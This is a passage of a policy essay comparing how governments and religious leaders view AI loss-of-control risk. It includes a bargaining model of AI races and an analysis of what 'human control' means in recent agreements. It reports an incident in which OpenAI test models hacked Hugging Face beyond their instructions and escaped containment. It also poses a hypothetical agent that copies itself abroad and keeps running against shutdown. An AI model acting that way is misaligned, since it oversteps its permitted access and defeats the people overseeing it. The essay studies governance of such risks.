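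The warnings in Rome and Beijing may both come from a fairly small group of computer scientists. The Vatican's departments attributed the fear of extinction to AI researchers, Paolo Benanti drafted his appeal with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and the commentary on *Qiushi*'s website cited Hinton. Writers in both places fitted the warnings to their own doctrines, but none of them reached the warnings from doctrine alone.

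Their leaders have said less about loss of control. Leo left the departments' warning out of his encyclical, and Xi has mentioned the risk only briefly. Leo wants politics to slow AI down, which Beijing refuses to do. The Holy See has no AI companies to hold back, while China has several and is trying to catch up with a rival. Marxism gives Beijing another reason to hurry, but a government in China's position would probably hurry without it.

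### Leo XIV and Peter Thiel

Leo and Thiel are both Christians, but they disagree about restraint in a way that their views of the risk would not predict. Thiel accepts that AI could bring civilisation down and still opposes restraint, while Leo asks for restraint but hardly mentions that possibility. Even an openly stated belief about the risk can therefore be a poor guide to the policy a speaker supports.

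A distinction that the political scientists Judith Goldstein and Robert Keohane drew in *Ideas and Foreign Policy* (1993) helps explain this. Besides worldviews, people hold principled beliefs about right and wrong and causal beliefs about cause and effect. Thiel's causal belief is that an international authority over technology would become a tyranny. The Catholic Church has long been more hopeful about such authorities. John XXIII called for a worldwide public authority in 1963, and Benedict XVI renewed the call in 2009. So a religious worldview might still predict someone's AI policy, but through what it teaches about government rather than about the soul.

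Thiel, unlike the pope, invests in technology companies that regulation could harm, so their different policies may not come from their beliefs at all.

In Goldstein and Keohane's terms, the claim that machines have no soul is part of a worldview, while an estimate of how likely people are to lose control of AI is a causal belief. The dismissal hypothesis is true only if the worldview determines the estimate. Their book has little evidence on whether this happens, because nearly all its cases come from societies with the same modern Western worldview.

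### China and the United States during 2026

Neither China nor the United States changed its official view of human beings in 2026, but their leaders' statements about AI changed several times. In September 2025, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios told the UN Security Council that the United States "totally rejects" attempts by international bodies to govern AI, according to Digital Watch's *UNGA 80, US rejects a centralised AI rulebook*. The following May, Trump said that he and Xi had discussed "standard guardrails" in Beijing. Gizmodo's *Trump Says He Discussed ‘Standard’ AI Safety Guardrails With Xi* disputes that any such standard exists. But the two presidents agreed to start a dialogue between their governments, according to Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S*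 (2026).

On 2 June Trump signed an order that lets developers give the government up to 30 days' access to their most advanced models before release. Tanner and colleagues note that the order is voluntary and expressly rules out compulsory licensing.

By late September, Trump wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", a position that *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (Gold, 2026) contrasts with Xi's. The same week, Xi told Trump that their countries could jointly prevent the misuse of AI, according to *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026). In November, Xi asked for coordination to keep AI under human control, while Trump opposed global rules (*Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, EconoTimes, 2026).

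A day later, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions involving AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that in the same interview he urged American laboratories to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models.

Both worldviews stayed the same, so they cannot explain these changes, although they could still affect how worried each government was at the start. The American shift in spring followed news about hacking. In *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, Singer (2026) writes that the newest models had found security flaws that experts had missed for decades, and that Bessent had warned of large-scale attacks on American banks. Washington feared what people would do with such models. The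 November agreement likewise limits what commanders may leave to a machine, and does not cover a machine that escapes their control. China moved more clearly towards naming loss of control as a risk, though its minister of state security still ranked other threats first.

### The break-in of July 2026

OpenAI had told the models it was testing to attempt advanced hacking and had reduced their safeguards for the test, so some observers were not surprised when the models attacked Hugging Face, which OpenAI had not told them to do. ABC News' *OpenAI says rogue AI models broke free from human control* (2026) quotes the computer scientist John Thickstun, who noted that investors hear stories about dangerous models as stories about powerful ones. The break-in was real, although OpenAI did have a financial motive to sound alarming.

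Two days after the disclosure, Revell (2026) reported in *White House monitoring after OpenAI models escaped containment and hacked Hugging Face* that the White House was monitoring the incident. Members of Congress went further by proposing legislation. A bill by the Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran would let the Department of Homeland Security step in when a model takes dangerous actions that its developer did not expect, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *OpenAI模型失控引白宫关注，国会议员提出AI紧急关停法案* (2026) ("OpenAI Model's Loss of Control Draws White House Attention; Lawmakers Propose AI Emergency Shutdown Bill"). Six House members from both parties proposed a separate bill to require independent security audits of the most powerful models.

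Some of these politicians had long been worried. Before OpenAI made its disclosure, Lieu had warned that AI could destroy the world, and Senator Mark Warner had called for the National Security Agency to test advanced models. The administration changed less. On 29 September Trump and AI executives signed a "morally binding" commitment. *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026) criticises it for leaving audits to the companies' own boards and giving no public authority the power to impose penalties.

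Elsewhere, people also mostly interpreted the event to fit what they already believed. The writer on *Qiushi*'s website blamed the American preference for letting markets lead, and critics of corporate power blamed OpenAI's managers. *Out of Bounds* (Mehta 2026), from CSIS, found serious flaws in both the laboratories' security and the government's oversight of AI.

The break-in cannot be the origin of most official concern. OpenAI disclosed it on 21 July, four days after Xi had called for measures to prevent loss of control, and Russia is the only state in the table that named the risk for the first time afterwards. The break-in may have strengthened existing concern, since the November essay in *Qiushi* and Andy Burnham's speech went well beyond what Chinese and British leaders had said before. But Burnham credited the AI Security Institute and his talks with laboratories, so even in his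 case the break-in was probably only part of the reason.

### Interests, experts and party politics

Goldstein and Keohane's null hypothesis was that interests and power can explain policy without reference to ideas. This hypothesis works well for explaining what states refuse to do. According to Singer, when American and Chinese officials first met to discuss AI, in Geneva in 2024, the United States sent technical experts to talk about extreme risks, while China sent foreign policy specialists who wanted an end to export controls on chips. Tanner and colleagues report that in the consultations before the UN's 2026 dialogue on AI, governments were the only group to put building up countries' AI capacity first, while most other groups put safety first.

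Interests explain less well which risks states recognise, as the warning in *Qiushi* showed. Britain and Japan both want growth from AI, but only Britain's government has put loss of control near the centre of its AI policy.

Contact with experts explains more of that difference. In 1992 the political scientist Peter Haas described "epistemic communities", networks of specialists who share beliefs about causes, standards of evidence and a policy aim. Governments turn to them when faced with a problem they don't understand. In earlier work on Mediterranean pollution, Haas had found that countries supported stronger measures once such specialists gained influence inside their governments. Even Algeria, which had suspected that pollution controls would hold back its industry, came to support the clean-up. Britain's AI Security Institute gives specialists a similar position inside government.

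China has had contact with foreign specialists for years. The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University have held unofficial talks on AI and national security since 2019, which helped prepare for the Geneva meeting, according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority*. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Ahead of Beijing* says its staff and colleagues presented work on loss of control at forums in Shanghai and Beijing, including a method for spotting early warning signs. Singer adds that Shanghai AI Lab has developed its own tests for extreme risks, and a co-founder of Anthropic found the results similar to his company's. But after five years of unofficial talks, Beijing still sent diplomats to Geneva to discuss chips. Expert contact may change officials' beliefs well before it affects their negotiating goals.

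AI also fits Haas's account less well than marine pollution did. Safety researchers share enough beliefs to count as an epistemic community, but AI researchers as a whole disagree about whether advanced systems will have drives of their own. A government can therefore choose experts who support the policy it already prefers. Trump's adviser David Sacks, an investor in the industry, gives a kind of expert advice.

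Party politics explains the clearest reversal in any of the cases, when Trump took office in January 2025 and revoked Biden's testing rules. It explains little elsewhere, since British supporters of restraint come from every main party, several American bills have sponsors from both parties, and China has no competition between parties.

### Judging the hypotheses

The dismissal hypothesis does not explain states' positions. No government in the table argues that people are safe from losing control of AI because machines have no soul or consciousness. Trump, one of the most dismissive leaders, insists that the intelligence is real.

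Individuals sometimes come close to this reasoning, as some of the American security professionals and the Archbishop of Canterbury did. People who warn about AI may encourage the same mistake. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found that a considerable share link loss of control to consciousness, sentience or other mental states. One author they cite expects AI to develop motives when it becomes aware of its own mortality. A reader who accepts that account and thinks machines can never be conscious has a good reason to dismiss the danger. The coin agent and the paperclip thought experiment give such a reader no similar reason. If this is right, people who believe in the soul should be more likely to dismiss warnings that mention sentience than warnings about capability, which an experiment could test.

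The protection hypothesis fits the cases better, mainly those of individuals. Benanti, Senator Josh Hawley and the evangelical leaders who wrote to Trump all connect human worth with the need to keep machines under control. But it also predicts that the firmest believers will be the most alarmed, yet the Holy See, which has the clearest doctrine of human uniqueness in the table, is below China and Britain on the scale. Belief in human uniqueness may give people who already fear losing control a stronger reason to resist it, without making people more likely to expect it.

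Of the three explanations, interest best accounts for policy, especially why governments that warn of a grave danger ask so little of their own companies. It fits the Russian case, but it explains the American reversal of 2025 only if interest includes domestic politics, and a definition that broad can explain almost any policy after the fact.

### Which danger, and for what reason

Another possibility is that worldviews affect which danger leaders name and how they justify restraint more than whether they recognise the risk. The evidence on justification is strong. Leo, Burnham and Modi all want humans to stay in charge, but Leo appeals to the belief that humans are made in God's image, Burnham to elected governments, and Modi to a Sanskrit motto about the welfare of all. Russia is the best test because its official worldview changed. Its stated reason for distrusting foreign machines changed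 too, from the interests of the working class to sovereignty and Russian values, but the danger it described stayed the same.

That example counts against the other half of the idea, because a new worldview did not bring a new danger. People with opposed worldviews also fear the same thing in many cases. Leo and the Marxist scholar Wang Xiaowei, for example, both expect the owners of machines to dominate everyone else.

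*The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) is a better guide to which danger people name. It compares three stories about AI, using one manifesto for each. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute warns of extinction, Marc Andreessen fears that caution will stop progress, and the Distributed AI Research Institute, a group critical of large technology companies, points to present-day surveillance, bias and exploitation. Leo's encyclical is closest to the third story, although the secular, left-wing people who tell it share little of his theology. Thiel's fears resemble Andreessen's, and the Bishop of Hereford's resemble those of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Leo, Thiel and the bishop all believe in the soul, so their differences must come from something else, such as their views of markets and political power.

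One manifesto cannot represent a whole movement, and governments mix these stories freely. Oldenburg and Papyshev also cite an earlier comparison of policy documents from China, the United States, France and Germany. All four governments presented AI as inevitable and disruptive, but they drew on different cultural and political themes to say what should follow. The pattern here is similar, since governments share more of their basic picture of AI than their official philosophies would suggest.

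Worldviews do matter for some dangers. The Buddhist temple near Tokyo assumes that a funeral for a machine is harmless, while Vance found it disturbing. Which view a person takes depends on what they think a machine is.

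## Reaching agreement when states believe different things about the risk

Two governments can make a deal about a danger without agreeing on how large it is, as long as each has its own reason to keep the deal. A government needs a stronger reason if it expects to gain more by racing ahead or lose less from the race.

### An illustration with two states

The numbers in this example are invented, so only the reasoning applies to real governments. Two states each decide whether to race to build superintelligence or hold back. If both hold back, each scores 0. If only one races, it gains 10 and the other loses 6. If both race, neither gets ahead or gains anything. Any racing may also lead to a loss of control, which subtracts 100 from each state's score, whoever caused it. A state believes the probability of this catastrophe is *p* if one state races and 1.5*p* if both do, since rivals in a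 close race have more reason to cut corners.

The table gives one state's expected score, using its own belief about *p*.

| | The other state holds back | The other state races |
| --- | --- | --- |
| This state holds back | 0 | −6 − 100*p* |
| This state races | 10 − 100*p* | −150*p* |

If the other state holds back, a state does better by racing when 10 − 100*p* is greater than 0, which means *p* must be below 0.10. If the other state races, a state does better by racing too when −150*p* is greater than −6 − 100*p*, which means *p* must be below 0.12.

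A state that puts *p* below 0.10 therefore always races. Between 0.10 and 0.12, it does whatever the other state does. Above 0.12, it always holds back, even if its rival races, because joining in would avoid the loss of 6 from being left behind but add 50*p*, which is more than 6, to the expected loss from catastrophe.

Two states that hold the same belief about the risk can still struggle to cooperate. If both put *p* at 0.11, each scores 0 when both hold back and −16.5 when both race, and neither wants to race alone. Each needs only reassurance that the other will hold back. If both put *p* at 0.02, each would gain 8 by racing alone, so both race and each ends up with −3. Even two governments that think the danger is small could therefore benefit from a treaty, but it would have to make racing alone worse for each of them than holding back.

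Suppose one state puts *p* at 0.15 and the other at 0.02. The worried state holds back whatever the other does. The doubter races because it expects to gain 10 − 2 = 8. It will stop only for a payment, or under threat of a penalty, worth more than 8. The worried state expects −6 − 15 = −21 if the doubter races and 0 if it stops, so it would pay up to 21. Any payment between 8 and 21 leaves both better off by their own estimates, without either having to change the other's mind.

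The worried state would not get the same result by threatening to race. Carrying out the threat would lower its score from −21 to −22.5, and the doubter would race anyway, because it would expect −3 from racing and −8 from holding back.

Evidence can reduce the payment needed for agreement. Each percentage point added to the doubter's estimate of the risk lowers the payment it needs to stop by 1, so test results that raised its estimate from 2 to 6 per cent would halve the payment from 8 to 4. Above 10 per cent, it would stop without payment. But a government that doubts the danger because of what it thinks machines are may not respond to test results at all, and agreement would then depend entirely on payments or penalties.

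States have made bargains of this kind. China and India stayed out of the 1987 Montreal Protocol, which phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, until richer members agreed in 1990 to set up a fund to help poorer countries make the change. The treaty also restricted trade in the chemicals with countries that refused to join. But substitutes were becoming available and inspectors knew exactly which chemicals to look for, neither of which is true of superintelligence.

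### What the example leaves out

The doubter might take the money and race in secret. Suppose it receives 12 for holding back and loses this payment if inspectors catch it cheating, but keeps the 8 it gains from racing either way. Cheating is then worth 8 plus 12 times the chance of not being caught, so the doubter stays honest only if the chance of detection is above two-thirds. Even at 21, the most the worried state would pay, the chance of detection has to be above about 38 per cent. If it is lower, no payment acceptable to both states will secure compliance.

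Most proposals for detection start from computer chips, because training the largest models takes so many. In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit suggested that chips should occasionally save a snapshot of the model they are training. Inspectors could then compare the snapshots with the developer's declared record of the training run. This might reveal a huge secret project, but it would be less useful for detecting progress that came from better algorithms and needed few chips.

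Beliefs also change, sometimes away from caution. A government that held back because it put the risk at 11 per cent might lower its estimate after ten quiet years, even if the restraint was what kept them quiet. Governments can also lie about their beliefs. A state that really put *p* at 0.09 would stop for anything above 1, but it could ask for more than 8 by claiming to believe 0.02. Paying doubters therefore gives states an incentive to profess doubt, which is another reason to distrust official statements as evidence of belief.

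Perhaps the least realistic assumption is that a state gains nothing from racing except a lead over the other state. Prime Minister Modi wants AI for growth and public services whether or not India gets ahead of anyone. A government like his would lose some of those benefits by holding back, even if every rival did the same, so it would want more in return for agreeing.

Published models of AI races mostly leave out differences of belief. *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models several teams that choose how much safety to sacrifice for speed and all understand the danger in the same way. More teams and more hostility between them could make disaster more likely. So could more information, because teams that know they are close to their rivals have more reason to cut corners. If that is right, inspections that reveal each country's progress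 could do harm as well as good, at least where nothing else restrains the race.

Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman, in *The Manhattan Trap* (2024), argue that a race to superintelligence defeats its own purpose. If a government thinks superintelligence would give its owner decisive military power, it should expect frightened rivals to consider attacking first and should worry about losing control. They think the rivals mainly lack trust, as do the two states at 0.11. A government that is sure it can control its machines will reject the part of the argument about losing control, but it may still fear a war. In the example, that fear would act as a penalty without changing the government's view of AI.

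### Agreement without shared reasons

A payment gives a state that doubts the danger a reason to cooperate that is unrelated to it. Governments may also support the same rule for different moral or religious reasons. In 1947 UNESCO asked thinkers from many traditions about the basis of human rights. Jacques Maritain, a French Catholic philosopher, wrote in his introduction to their replies that people with violently opposed ideologies had agreed on a list of rights. When someone expressed surprise, they said they agreed "on condition that no one asks us why".

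The Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which the UN adopted in 1948, follows the same approach. Brazil's delegates wanted it to say that God made people in his image, the belief Pope Leo bases human dignity on. The Chinese delegate, Peng Chun Chang, argued for leaving theology out of a text meant for everyone, and Brazil withdrew the proposal. No country voted against the declaration, but eight abstained, including the Soviet Union and Saudi Arabia.

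The legal scholar Cass Sunstein described such settlements in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (1995). Judges often agree on who should win a case while disagreeing about the underlying theory. People writing a constitution often agree on an abstract phrase such as "freedom of speech" while disagreeing about what it covers. People who agree on a particular action know what to do even if they don't know one another's reasons, whereas those who agree only on a phrase may be unsure what they have promised.

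Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas applied the idea to AI in *Bridging the Gap* (2021). They argued that people who worry about existing harms and people who worry about catastrophe could support the same policies without settling which matters more. PauseAI and Benjamin Jensen showed this kind of agreement when they both welcomed the encyclical.

Critics object that such texts only postpone the argument until someone has to enforce them. The history of human rights mostly supports this objection. Governments took until 1966 to turn the declaration into binding treaties, and they split its contents into two covenants, largely because Western and communist states disagreed about which rights a court could enforce. The United States has never ratified the covenant on economic and social rights, and China has signed but never ratified the one on civil and political rights. Yet postponing the argument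 had some value, because the declaration gave dissidents and later governments a standard to appeal to.

Chinese Party writers expect practical cooperation to reduce such disputes. *携手构建公正合理的全球人工智能治理体系* (2026) ("Building a Fair and Reasonable Global AI Governance System Together"), a commentary on *Qiushi*'s website, rejects any single regulatory template. Like the journal's November essay, it proposes that countries start with subjects such as disaster relief, and it predicts that their differences over how to carry out rules will gradually narrow. Officials who have worked together on flood warnings may well trust one another more, but the question of when to switch off a powerful AI system will not have come up, so they will not know whether they agree on it.

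### A ban on something a signatory thinks impossible

ControlAI and the scientists and religious figures who wrote to Pope Leo want an international ban on developing superintelligence, at least until it is safe. A government that thinks superintelligence impossible expects neither the gain of 10 nor the catastrophe, so it would give up nothing by signing and might win some goodwill. A government that thinks superintelligence is possible and controllable would be giving up the whole gain. President Trump, who treats AI as a race to be won, would presumably want large concessions in return.

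A government that signs an agreement readily because it doesn't believe in the risk might enforce it weakly. Companies are trying to build superintelligence, so enforcement would require the government to license data centres, hire inspectors and sometimes stop a profitable project. Few finance ministers would pay for that to prevent something they consider impossible. The government might also miss a breach, since its officials would see an alarming test result as company publicity.

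Disbelief does not always have this effect. When President Nixon gave up biological weapons in 1969, his advisers thought the weapons added little to a nuclear arsenal. The United States then joined the 1972 convention that banned them, and largely kept its promise even though the convention provided for no inspections. The Soviet Union, which saw a use for the weapons, also joined but secretly built an enormous biological weapons programme. But the United States only had to close its own programme, whereas a government enforcing a ban on superintelligence would have to police private firms.

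Negotiators could make a ban harder to neglect by applying it to something measurable, such as training runs above a certain size. A sceptical official can count chips without believing in superintelligence. But a sceptical government would have more reason to refuse this ban than a vague one, because a limit on chips would also affect ordinary AI products that it wants.

A conditional promise could avoid part of this problem. Howard Raiffa showed in *The Art and Science of Negotiation* (1982) that people who disagree about the odds of an event can both gain from a contract that depends on it. Suppose the doubter who expects to gain 8 by racing thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that any model will ever pass an agreed test of its ability to evade shutdown. Promising to stop racing if a model passes would reduce the doubter's expected gain by 5 per cent of 8, or 0.4. A state that thinks such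 a result is likely would value the promise far more. Both states would have to agree on the test and who runs it before they knew the result.

### Washington and Beijing

In November 2024 President Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed in Lima that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. They did not need to share a view of AI to agree on this. A leader who thinks machines have no conscience, one who fears software errors and one who wants to keep command of his own arsenal can all support the rule. The agreement is clearer than most statements on AI because it concerns a particular action.

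The statement also required little of either country. The United States had already promised in its 2022 nuclear review to keep a human "in the loop", and China had no obvious wish to let AI control its missiles. The statement includes no way to check compliance, and it does not specify what AI may do before the decision to use nuclear weapons. If an AI system reported an attack and a president had ten minutes to respond, the president would still formally be in control but might have little choice except to believe the report.

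The two governments went further after Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that they agreed to create a channel for AI-related incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and a channel for "SI incidents", while the Chinese text uses "AI" for both. According to CBS News, the White House said the leaders had agreed on Trump's term. Beijing kept its own. The dialogue still went ahead, and in this case the difference in terms probably did no harm.

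Disagreement over what counts as an "incident" would matter much more. In November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he wanted each government to be able to quickly alert the other when one of its models causes serious trouble. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that public statements do not specify who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. Even OpenAI at first took the Hugging Face break-in for an ordinary security problem. A government that doubts AI can escape control would probably classify such a case as hacking and might not send a warning.

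In *Before the first AI crisis* (2026), Kelly, Mishra and Murphy note that the September summit ended without a formal AI agreement, and their full title says that Washington and Beijing need "a habit of talking". That need is a good reason to have a channel even if its definitions are poor. A channel that carries real warnings could also give a doubting government evidence it would not accept from a campaign group. According to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026), Bessent's agenda for the talks includes how to assess advanced models before deployment. Those discussions might eventually provide the kind of test that a conditional promise needs.

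Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump said afterwards that they wanted at least minimum guardrails but had not discussed what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Bessent was more specific the next day, but he gave two different standards. AsiaOne reports that he first said humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and later that no "major military operation" should begin without a human. A small drone strike without human approval would violate the first standard but might meet the second.

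In China's official account, Xinhua's *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (2026) ("Xi Jinping Meets US President Trump"), Xi asks for closer coordination to guard against AI's security risks and to keep AI always under human control. The account does not mention guardrails or military decisions, but such accounts are selective, so the omission does not prove that Xi refused Bessent's rule. Washington has publicly described a narrow military promise and Beijing a very broad principle, and neither has published a text that contains both. Udinmwen notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) that neither side has explained how the arrangement will work.

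The two governments have things to bargain with. Three days before the meeting, Washington tightened China's access to advanced chips, and China can restrict supplies of rare earths, metals that electronics firms need. Either could serve as a reward or a penalty, but Bessent said that competition over AI would not affect the military agreement. Keeping the subjects apart protects the agreement from trade disputes, but it also means neither government is offering the other much reason to accept a more demanding one. It isn't clear which government would have to make concessions to the other, since the Party's journal has published material about threats to human survival while Beijing refuses to slow down.

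### Geneva, Manchester and Singapore

Governments have argued about human control of weapons for longer than about superintelligence. On 21 November 2026 a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed to start developing international rules on autonomous weapons. According to the Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (November 2026), the agreement followed 13 years of discussion, and experts now have two years to write a text. The conference left open whether the rules will be binding. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the lack of a treaty mandate to American and Russian opposition.

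The delegations also mean different things by control. American policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which lets a commander approve a mission and leave the weapon to choose targets within it. Russia has argued that each state should decide for itself how to exercise control. The Holy See wants a person to make each decision to kill, because only a person can be morally responsible. In 2018 China supported a ban on fully autonomous lethal weapons, but its definition covered only weapons that, among other things, nobody could stop once they had started. Hardly any army would want such a weapon, so China would give up almost nothing by supporting the ban.

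All these countries have stayed in the Geneva talks because none of them has had to choose a definition. The experts will have to choose one or produce rules that let each army continue as before. The conference works by consensus, which makes the second outcome more likely.

Britain wants to use its 2027 G20 presidency to reach a broader agreement, the Manchester Compact. The G20 includes every state compared here except the Holy See. According to the Prime Minister's Office, the compact would have four guardrails. First, AI should do what "we" want, and people should be able to tell when it is going wrong and step in. Second, developers should tell governments and the public about risks and report incidents quickly. Third, independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks. Fourth, the public should be confident that AI is a force for good.

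Governments with different beliefs could agree most easily on incident reports and independent checks, because these are actions they can take without agreeing about the risk. A government that worries only about cyberattacks still has reason to want both. The guardrail about what "we" want is much harder to interpret. Washington might take "we" to mean the company or the commander, while Beijing might take it to mean the Party and the state. Burnham, whose speech tied AI's future to elected governments, might take it to mean the voting public. Two of these readings could conflict within a single country.

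The AI Security Institute is due to publish details of new standards for discussion before the G20 leaders meet in Miami in mid-December. These standards could turn part of the principle into tests that laboratories can run. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the government will seek international agreement before it introduces a dedicated AI law. British companies will therefore not face rules that their rivals escape. But Britain would be asking others for promises it has not yet written into its own law, and a sceptical government could reasonably wonder how much of a burden Britain is prepared to accept.

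Scientists have found it easier to agree in detail. *The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), written after a conference of more than 100 people from 11 countries, sets out research priorities in AI safety, including how to assess the risk of losing control. Staff from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Tsinghua University, Shanghai AI Laboratory, ControlAI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute contributed. The document defines intelligence as the "ability to accomplish goals" and control as monitoring a system and intervening where needed, so nobody had to say whether a machine could have a mind. It adds that its definitions are no better than anyone else's.

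The contributors spoke only for themselves and left out policy research, so the agreement obliges no government to do anything. It may still help governments reach an agreement of their own. Song and colleagues look for "areas of mutual interest" where rivals would gain by sharing safety work, such as ways to verify what others are doing. They compare this with Boeing and Airbus, which compete for customers but cooperate on aviation safety. The comparison is limited because both manufacturers know that aircraft crash, whereas a government that thinks loss of control is impossible has less reason to share research on preventing it.

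### One runaway agent under six versions of human control

An imaginary case shows how much these uses of "human control" differ. Suppose an AI agent that controls no weapons copies itself from an American company's data centre to servers in several countries and keeps running while engineers try to stop it.

| Text or statement | What human control means in it | Would the runaway agent break it? |
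| --- | --- | --- |
| Biden and Xi, 2024 | People decide whether to use nuclear weapons | No |
| Bessent's account, November 2026 | A person takes part in military decisions, or at least major ones | No |
| China's account, November 2026 | AI always stays under human control | Yes |
| UN talks on autonomous weapons | People supervise the use of force, to a degree still in dispute | No |
| Manchester Compact, as proposed | AI does what "we" want, and people can step in | Yes |
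| *The Singapore Consensus* | Someone monitors a system and intervenes where needed | It would be a failure of control, but the text imposes no duty |

Neither of the two official formulas that cover the agent, Xi's and Burnham's, specifies who must do what when it escapes. The narrower military promises are clearer but do not cover the agent. If all these governments signed a declaration that "humans must control AI", each could later say it had kept its word. Washington might treat the escape as a cybercrime, and Beijing might blame the American company. Pope Leo, who wants AI "disarmed", might object even after the company recaptured its agent, because the company's few owners would be back in control.

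Negotiators could avoid some of this by specifying what governments must do. They might require any government that finds such an agent to warn the others within 24 hours, and any country hosting copies to shut down the servers involved. Britain's cyber security bill already sets a 24-hour limit for reporting serious attacks on essential services. A government could sign because it fears superintelligence or only because it expects human hackers. Officials would still have to act quickly on a warning they might not believe, and the rule would not slow the race that produced the agent.
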